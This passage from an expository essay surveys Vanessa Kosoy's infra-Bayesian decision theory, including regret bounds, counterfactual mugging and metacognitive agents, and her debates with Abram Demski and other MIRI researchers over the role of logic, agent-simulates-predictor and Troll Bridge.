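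The third version adds noise to the second, so Omega sometimes fills the box for an agent it expects to take both. If this happens with probability ε, a wrong prediction survives n rounds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01 and 500 rounds, that is about 0.7%. In a single round the agent is still indifferent, but over many rounds it comes to prefer the better policy.

A more general theorem in the same post shows that if a problem satisfies pseudocausality, policies that are optimal for the infra-Bayesian model as the agent becomes more patient are also optimal for the problem itself. Kosoy treats pseudocausality as a fairness condition, weaker than the one causal decision theory needs. How serious the excluded case is depends on whether real predictors are ever free of noise. When the noise is small, the guarantee takes effect slowly.

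### Counterfactual mugging

Kosoy's position on counterfactual mugging has changed. In 2019 she wrote that no incomplete model could express Omega's rule, so the agent would have to commit in advance, and its commitments would have to expire after a finite time. By the 2021 AXRP interview, she counted it among the problems that infra-Bayesianism solves.

Each environment in the set now comes with the complete policy that Omega predicts, including what the agent does on heads. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads, and on tails pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would pay on heads. An agent that pays earns $4,950 on average if Omega predicts it correctly. If Omega wrongly expects a refusal, heads leads to a contradiction, which counts as much as the best outcome of $10,000, and tails earns nothing, for an average of $5,000. The paying agent's worst case is therefore $4,950. An agent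 that refuses earns nothing if Omega predicts it correctly, so paying has the better worst case. The problem satisfies pseudocausality because the coin lands heads half the time, which regularly tests whether the agent will pay.

The agent must also still want to pay after it sees heads. If it only updates each distribution in its set on that observation, it may abandon its original plan. Kosoy and Appel therefore replaced sets of distributions with more general objects that also track the utility at stake in the branches that did not happen. Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already found an equivalent update rule.

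The calculation does not fully answer her earlier question of how an agent could learn Omega's rule. It shows that an agent with the right model among its hypotheses must pay to keep its regret low, but not how the agent would come to have that model.

### Regret bounds

The strongest theorems concern simpler settings than these. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of many options and nothing carries over to the next round except possibly the adversary's memory. If linear constraints of a certain kind define the sets of possible outcomes, as in the traffic lights example, her algorithm has a regret of Õ(√T) over T rounds, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. In some cases where the best option beats every alternative by a clear margin, regret grows only logarithmically.

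Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to episodic reinforcement learning. With S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, they prove a regret bound of Õ(H√(S³AT)), whereas the earlier bound for this setting grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, ignoring the other factors, the earlier bound gives 10,000 and the new one 1,000. Appel and Kosoy also show which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. Their algorithm forms its beliefs by imitating a prediction market, which Kosoy's announcement, *New paper infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory*, describes as a tight connection to logical induction. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

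*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with Õ(√T) regret for a special case of the bandits in Kosoy's thesis. The algorithm keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible and picks the option that looks best after a penalty for outcomes outside the estimate. It stays with that option until the outcomes stray too far from the estimate, then widens the estimate. This happens only about log T times. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a bound of T^(2/3) themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

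The efficient case is narrow because it requires the possible options and the possible outcomes to each form a ball. If the outcomes form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of results, the problem becomes NP-hard. The difficulty usually comes from finding the best option, which is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. But Kosoy and Pathak construct a case where this step is easy and learning is still hard, which confirms Pathak's earlier suspicion that the whole class of hypotheses matters.

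All these bounds assume that the agent gets a fresh start each round or episode, so none of them deals with traps. They also assume that some useful partial description of the world is true, which is weaker than assuming that the agent has a complete model of it.

Kosoy has announced a further result, infra-Bayesian haggling, without a full proof. In a repeated game between two infra-Bayesian agents, the existing theory guarantees each agent only what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the payoff from mutual defection. Kosoy finds this disappointing, since an agent can get that much by learning only the rules of the game. With haggling, she says, the agents converge to outcomes that are Pareto efficient, meaning that neither could do better without the other doing worse. In the 2019 thread she had doubted that good agents in general should be expected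 to do this. The claim depends on assumptions about the learning algorithm that she does not yet fully understand. She writes that the agents seem to reach these outcomes by trial and error, without forming a theory of each other's minds.

### An agent that looks for itself in the universe

So far the agent stands outside its world, because its hypotheses are about what it will observe after each action. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this Cartesian privilege. A physical theory can be simple when it describes particles or fields, but very complicated when it describes the colours at each point of someone's retina. To test the theory, the agent also needs bridge rules, which translate the state of the universe into its own inputs.

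In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives the example of an AI whose camera someone covers with a towel, turning every pixel black. The AI might then consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would find this absurd because nothing is special about one camera, but if the AI measures simplicity in terms of its own inputs, "all pixels black" is a very simple condition, and the hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics. Such an agent also can't make sense of evolution or cosmology as explanations of its own existence, since its hypotheses begin with its first input.

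Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she developed with Appel. A hypothesis describes the universe and the computations it runs, from no particular point of view. The agent knows its own source code, looks for places where the universe runs it, and should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere, the agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis. The idea grew out of the metacognitive agent, which learns about the outputs of programs. Kosoy expects to solve many problems about predictors with the older kind of agent, without physicalism, but physicalism's fairness condition is weaker than pseudocausality.

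A physicalist agent's values concern which programs run and what they output. The theory's mathematics permits only values on which running another program never makes things worse, a restriction known as the monotonicity problem. Such an agent could not prefer an empty universe to one containing only a life of misery. Many people have that preference, so physicalism in this form can't represent their values.

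When Kosoy compared the variants of infra-Bayesianism, she wrote that no one had yet described the learning theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism. She criticized other decision theories on the grounds that a type of model means little without an algorithm for learning it. By that standard, her own account of embedded agents is still unfinished.

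## How do MIRI researchers defend a role for logic?

MIRI's researchers used logic to study reasoning, though they did not expect advanced AI to run on theorem provers. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three of the institute's papers. One of Open Philanthropy's own advisers doubted that the logical puzzles in them would matter, since real agents will be heuristic reasoners that use logic only where it helps. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agrees that practical systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". But he expects any general intelligence to reason under heavy deductive limits, unable to work out everything that follows from what it knows. To study such reasoning, MIRI needed a way to write down claims like "this program outputs 7", and logic is the main tool mathematics has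 for that. Soares says he would happily use a better one.

He doesn't think heuristics solve the problem. If the thing a heuristic approximates would fail, the heuristic probably won't do well either. He concedes that people will probably never prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that a well-founded probabilistic reasoner would probably avoid the paradoxes that affect provers, much as humans mostly manage to trust themselves. He studies the paradoxes because they show where the theory of reasoning has gaps.

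One such gap appears when two copies of a deterministic program play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each copy ought to notice that the other will make the same choice it does. To compare cooperating with defecting, the program needs probabilities for statements about its own output, one of which is bound to be false.

Another reviewer cared more about whether a given system behaves sensibly now than about what a reasoner does in the limit, and pointed to recent fixes for overconfidence in reinforcement learning. Soares thinks this is good research, but he expects the machine learning community to do it without MIRI's help.

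In *Comment on decision theory*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger makes a similar case for the institute's work on counterfactuals and coordination. He argues that trial and error might produce a probabilistic reasoner without anyone understanding probability theory, as evolution did with humans, but its designers would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or to find the root cause of a fault. He compares decision theory to the law of gravitation, which doesn't look much like rocket engineering but makes it far easier.

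A sceptic can point out that updateless decision theory and logical induction do little to explain a system like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player. But probability theory and game theory did help people build such systems, so the objection amounts to a doubt that the newer theories will be as successful, or will arrive in time. Kosoy doesn't share the sceptic's doubt about theory, and she wants a theory of agents for much the same reasons as Bensinger. His analogy gives no reason to base that theory on logic.

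### Practice on logical questions

Abram Demski, who was a MIRI researcher when he debated Kosoy in 2019, accepts much of her view. He agrees that one can't separate learning from decision-making, and that one should judge an agent on a sequence of problems because any learner may fail on a particular one. But he disputes her claim that an agent can judge its hypotheses by their predictions alone and doesn't need logic.

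Demski replies that the same argument would also eliminate prediction. An agent wants reward, so it could score whole strategies by the reward they earn, without requiring them to predict anything. If a strategy would benefit from predictions, it could make them internally. A regret bound on reward therefore gives no obvious reason to prefer agents that predict. Yet an agent that models the world can learn a lot by watching before it takes any action. Demski's explanation is that reward is often scarce, while predictions get plenty of feedback, and whatever is good at predicting tends to be useful for acting.

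Demski thinks logical questions can help in the same way. An agent might train the reasoning it will later need by making up mathematical puzzles and checking its answers. If an agent picks up chess quickly after learning the rules, he suspects it is learning from games it plays in its head. He admits that he can't state this as a precise conjecture, and that the benefit might be only a better prior over strategies.

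This also suggests a way to handle a choice that comes only once, which ordinary regret bounds don't cover. The agent may never have faced the choice before, but it can learn by reasoning about many similar and smaller cases. Demski's slogan is that in logical time, all games are iterated games. He uses "logical time" to mean, roughly, the order in which a reasoner works things out, rather than the order in which events happen to it.

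Demski attaches a condition, which he credits to Jack Gallagher. The theorist may analyse a problem as part of a sequence, but the agent must not be told what the sequence is. Demski's own averaging decision theory broke this rule by choosing the strategy with the best average record over a training sequence. For example, in counterlogical mugging, a mathematical fact that the agent hasn't worked out replaces the coin of counterfactual mugging. The agent decides whether to pay Omega by looking up how often Omega paid out in the sequence, but whoever chose that sequence had already done the hard part of the problem.

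### Which notion of regret?

Kosoy answered that making up puzzles isn't necessarily a bad idea, but Demski should say exactly what advantage it confers. She could point to natural models in which prediction helps an agent do well but knew of none in which logic does, though she said she would be very interested to be proved wrong. She also objected to his remark that "learning-theoretic agents" don't get things right on the first try. She replied that there are no such agents, only agents with good learning-theoretic properties, and that if learning theory proves a property impossible, logic can't provide it either.

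Kosoy asked how an agent could ever learn the rules of chess without a training sequence. Demski was assuming an agent with enough experience to learn the rules, perhaps indirectly, but not enough to learn to play well, so it has to work out the rest by thinking. Kosoy agreed that the bottleneck is sometimes computation rather than data.

Demski came to think that he and Kosoy used regret differently. Kosoy had a fairly fixed notion of it and wanted algorithms that achieve good bounds, while Demski was still looking for a notion that captures what he wants to understand. He gave the example of logical induction. People make reasonable guesses about unproved mathematical statements, and he thinks the theory explained what it means to do this well, even though its algorithm is hopelessly slow and can't be how people do it. He considers it a separate question whether the theory also helps an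 agent earn more reward.

Kosoy didn't accept this description, because she too keeps refining her notion of regret. She acknowledged that logical induction had influenced her move from pure Bayesianism towards incomplete models, but she didn't think the logic was the important part.

Demski's reply is partly convincing, since a theorist can't state a requirement before knowing roughly what it should require. But it gives no way to test his main claim. Unless someone defines the regret that practice on logical questions is supposed to reduce, nobody can prove that the practice reduces it, or that an agent without logic would do worse.

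### When the agent can simulate the predictor

The disagreement becomes more concrete in a variant of Newcomb's problem called agent simulates predictor, in which the agent has far more computing power than Omega. The agent can simulate Omega, find out whether the opaque box is full, and then take both boxes because it already knows what they contain. Omega can't run the agent in full, but it can work out that an agent like this will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent too slow to simulate Omega might have got the million.

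In the comments on Finnveden's post, Demski feared that Kosoy's learner would settle on taking both boxes, or never settle at all. When it takes both, the hypothesis that its choice controls Omega predicts more money from taking one, but when it takes one, the hypothesis that its choice makes no difference predicts more from taking both.

Kosoy expects the agent to take one box if Omega learns from past choices, but this holds only for a patient agent. Demski therefore supposed that the meetings are so far apart that the agent cares little about the next one. If Omega expects the agent to repeat its last choice and the boxes hold the usual sums, taking one box costs the agent $1,000 today and gains it $1,000,000 next time. The agent should then take both boxes only if the next round counts for less than a thousandth as much as this one. If the opaque box holds only $1,500, the threshold rises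 to two thirds.

Kosoy thinks that such an agent should take both boxes, because it prefers money now to more money later. Demski agrees if Omega's first guess is fixed. But suppose that Omega and the agent can both think before the first round, and that Omega has the agent's source code and can learn from similar cases, as a logical inductor would. Omega may then predict correctly from the start, in which case an agent that would take one box gets more even in the first round. Discounting can't explain why an agent that takes both boxes gets less in that round. And an agent facing its last problem of this kind has no future rounds that would give it a reason to take one box.

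Kosoy objected that Omega can't be reliable in this version if the agent has much more computing power, because the agent can work out Omega's prediction and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no reason to. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that Omega gets the first round right. It would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn, and then it would again learn that taking one box gets the box filled.

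Kosoy doubted whether the problem is fair. She once joked to Garrabrant that a "predictor" could be a single line of code that always defects, with a comment that it defects only because it knows the other player will. No agent should change its behaviour because of that comment. Demski accepted that some predictors are too weak to matter, and was willing to drop the purely logical versions of the problem as requirements. He still found it notable that one could build parallel problems for logic and for learning.

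He then proposed that the agent could decide early, while Omega can still follow its reasoning. It would spend the first part of its thinking time on smaller random problems of the same kind, and could discover there that being predictable sometimes pays. Kosoy called this "sort of reasonable" and showed how a learner that chooses which programs to run could do something similar. She used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the solution carries over to Newcomb's problem:

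1. At the start of each round, Omega sees the agent's current state and simulates the agent from there.
2. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that is too expensive for Omega. In that case Omega might, for example, assume that the agent will take both boxes.
3. The agent can learn the incomplete hypothesis "if I run no expensive programs and take one box, the box will be full". This guarantees $1,000,000 per round.
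4. If there is no way to exploit Omega, no policy earns more, so an agent with low regret must come to behave this way.

The agent could also learn exactly how Omega's prediction depends on the agent's state. That hypothesis doesn't specify which state the agent will be in, so it guarantees only $1,000 and doesn't affect what the agent finally does. The agent gets the million by choosing not to simulate Omega.

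This solution answers Demski's problem without using a theorem prover. However, the agent must take seriously the idea that merely running a program can affect the outside world. Kosoy finds that realistic, but it gives the agent more to learn. The solution also relies on repeated rounds, so it doesn't show that an agent meeting Omega only once would hold back.

### Metacognitive agents

The learner in this solution is an early form of the metacognitive agent. Kosoy first sketched that agent during her exchange with Demski, which she said had inspired it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the agent two interfaces. It acts on the world and observes it through the external one, as any reinforcement learner does, and it runs programs and sees their outputs through the internal one. It forms beliefs about computations by learning, as it does about everything else, and it can connect them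 to its beliefs about the world in a hypothesis such as "this physical process behaves like program P".

Kosoy uses such a hypothesis to explain how an agent could learn by reasoning before it observes. Suppose that a short program P fits the process but runs too slowly for its answers to arrive in time, and that a much longer program Q always gives the same answers quickly. A shorter program is a simpler hypothesis, so the agent needs fewer observations to learn that it fits. If P takes 50 bits to describe and Q takes 5,000, and each observation provides about one bit of evidence, the agent needs roughly 50 observations to learn that P fits and 5,000 to learn directly that Q fits. Instead, it can learn that P fits from about 50 observations and use its spare computing time to learn that P and Q agree, which lets it use Q.

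The agent may therefore change its beliefs about the world without any new observation, because it has learned something about a computation. Kosoy thinks one could turn the story into an exact requirement, with one limit on the number of physical samples and another on the number of mathematical samples. She had asked Demski for this kind of criterion.

The same division could help with traps, since running a program rarely does lasting harm. The agent could even hold a very broad hypothesis about the world, for instance that the world is a random sample from all computable ones, weighted by simplicity. This hypothesis is short, but working out how to act on it is hard, and the agent can get better at this by running programs. In principle, it could also use what it learns to improve its own learning. Kosoy expects to need infra-Bayesian hypotheses here too, because some facts about computations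 are uncomputable and so no agent can learn them all.

These are still mostly plans. One of Kosoy's suggested starting points is a known result about finite automata, which are very simple machines. A learner can identify an unknown automaton with a reasonable number of questions if it can run the automaton on any input and get a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. A metacognitive agent that has to predict a series of outputs gets a counterexample from each mistake, so nobody needs to supply them.

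Logical induction also describes how to learn about computations, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises several objections to it. Its guarantees concern beliefs, while Kosoy wants guarantees about achieving goals. The guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful convergence rates. The method learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, whereas an agent should choose which programs are worth running. It doesn't account for how much computation it needs, or use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

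In his comments, Soares partly answers the complaint about computation. Earlier theories of ideal induction were uncomputable, so he considers a computable algorithm progress even though it takes doubly exponential time. This is a fair defence of logical induction as a first step, but it doesn't answer the objection about goals. Kosoy leaves open that logical induction may have a useful role inside a metacognitive agent.

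Kosoy has since said that Demski's idea about logical time is even more powerful than she realised in 2019. In her version, the computing power available for internal learning plays the role of logical time. She now suspects that learning algorithms arrive at deductive reasoning because it works, which would let an agent learn from experience which axioms are useful. Logic would then have a place in the theory as a product of learning.

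She had already given an example of how a single game can resemble a repeated one. Two players each submit a program, and each program receives the other's code. Both programs run at the same time and must always have an answer ready. At every step the run has a small chance of ending, and the answers at that moment become the players' moves. Since a late step counts only if the run gets that far, the expected payoff is the same as in a repeated game with discounting.

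Suppose that a program starts with "cooperate" and then copies the other program's answer with a delay of one step. Let mutual cooperation score 2, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 3, with a 1% chance of stopping at each step. A program that always defects against the copier scores 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02 on average, and one that always cooperates scores 2.

Here each program can run the other. Kosoy considers it a major unsolved problem how an agent could learn what source code means from many earlier opponents and then play well against a stranger it meets only once. She has only vague ideas about how to solve it, but she believes a solution exists.

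### Does Troll Bridge threaten a learner?

Demski's other challenge is *Troll Bridge*, where an agent that reasons about its own choice proves that crossing would mean disaster, and so gives up a safe reward. The proof relies on the step "if I crossed, I would have to be inconsistent". Demski objects to this kind of reasoning in general. A chess player considering a surprising move has to work out what it does before deciding that only a fool would play it. Otherwise the reasoning could be circular, with the player avoiding the move only because it looks insane, and the move looking insane only because the player avoids it.

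In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls it unfortunate but less severe when a pessimistic learner without proofs fails to cross the bridge, since that depends on its initial beliefs. One could make every learner fail by having the troll blow up the bridge unless the agent has a record of safe crossings. But no agent could build up such a record, so the bridge would always explode, and Demski sees nothing wrong with a learner that avoids it.

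Demski has also said that infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve Troll Bridge in a meaningful way, because it doesn't "respect logic". Kosoy asked for a concrete case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason. Demski explained that an agent respects logic if it gives probability 1 to statements with a short enough proof, or probability 0 to those with a short enough refutation. It wasn't obvious to him how to construct an interesting version of the problem for an agent without this property, and he was not claiming that an infra-Bayesian agent would fail. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian form of modal logic, and said that she didn't know what would come out.

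Troll Bridge is not yet evidence against Kosoy's theory. It would become relevant if a metacognitive agent learned to trust proofs about itself, and she expects a good learner to pick up deductive reasoning.

### Working where errors are visible

In 2022 Kosoy wrote that MIRI had been "very gung-ho" about logic and causal networks while mostly ignoring learning theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, disagreed. He said that MIRI had looked under street lights, where the light was better, while other people blundered around in the dark until they reached a bad solution that they could no longer recognise as bad. He said MIRI wanted to train researchers in areas with sharp formal criteria, where even an inexperienced thinker has to accept when an answer is wrong.

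Kosoy asked whether he meant that the work was an exercise for harder problems, or that MIRI had little hope of solving them directly. If it was an exercise, she thought it had served its purpose and perhaps outlived it. If MIRI had little hope, she found the pessimism unjustified, because game theory, information theory and the theory of computation had all begun with a vague concept and little data, and had succeeded. She thought that searching under the street light had helped to define several problems, including Newcombian ones and the problem of trusting an agent smarter than oneself, but that the solutions were somewhere else.

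Yudkowsky had said something similar in a 2016 email that Soares appends to his comments. He describes MIRI's more complicated results as "flailing around" in a confusing subject, and expects the techniques that finally work to have very simple cores. He thought much of the benefit would come from stating problems so clearly that people can see they are open. By that measure the work on logic did fairly well, for example with the five-and-ten problem, but this argument is a weaker defence of logic as the foundation for a finished theory.

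Demski has continued to work on decision theory and on tiling theorems, which describe when an agent would trust a successor that reasons as it does. In a recent account of what makes a decision problem legitimate, he proposes to test a decision procedure by placing it in a problem and seeing how it performs. The problem should be calibrated, meaning that the beliefs it gives the procedure match what then happens. He regards calibration as a convenient stand-in for a learning-theoretic treatment, and would give it up only for more realistic guarantees about learning. On his preferred definition, updateless decision theory is optimal for any calibrated problem, but only once someone has supplied a prior. Demski considers it a real drawback of the theory that nobody knows which mathematical truths the prior should already contain.
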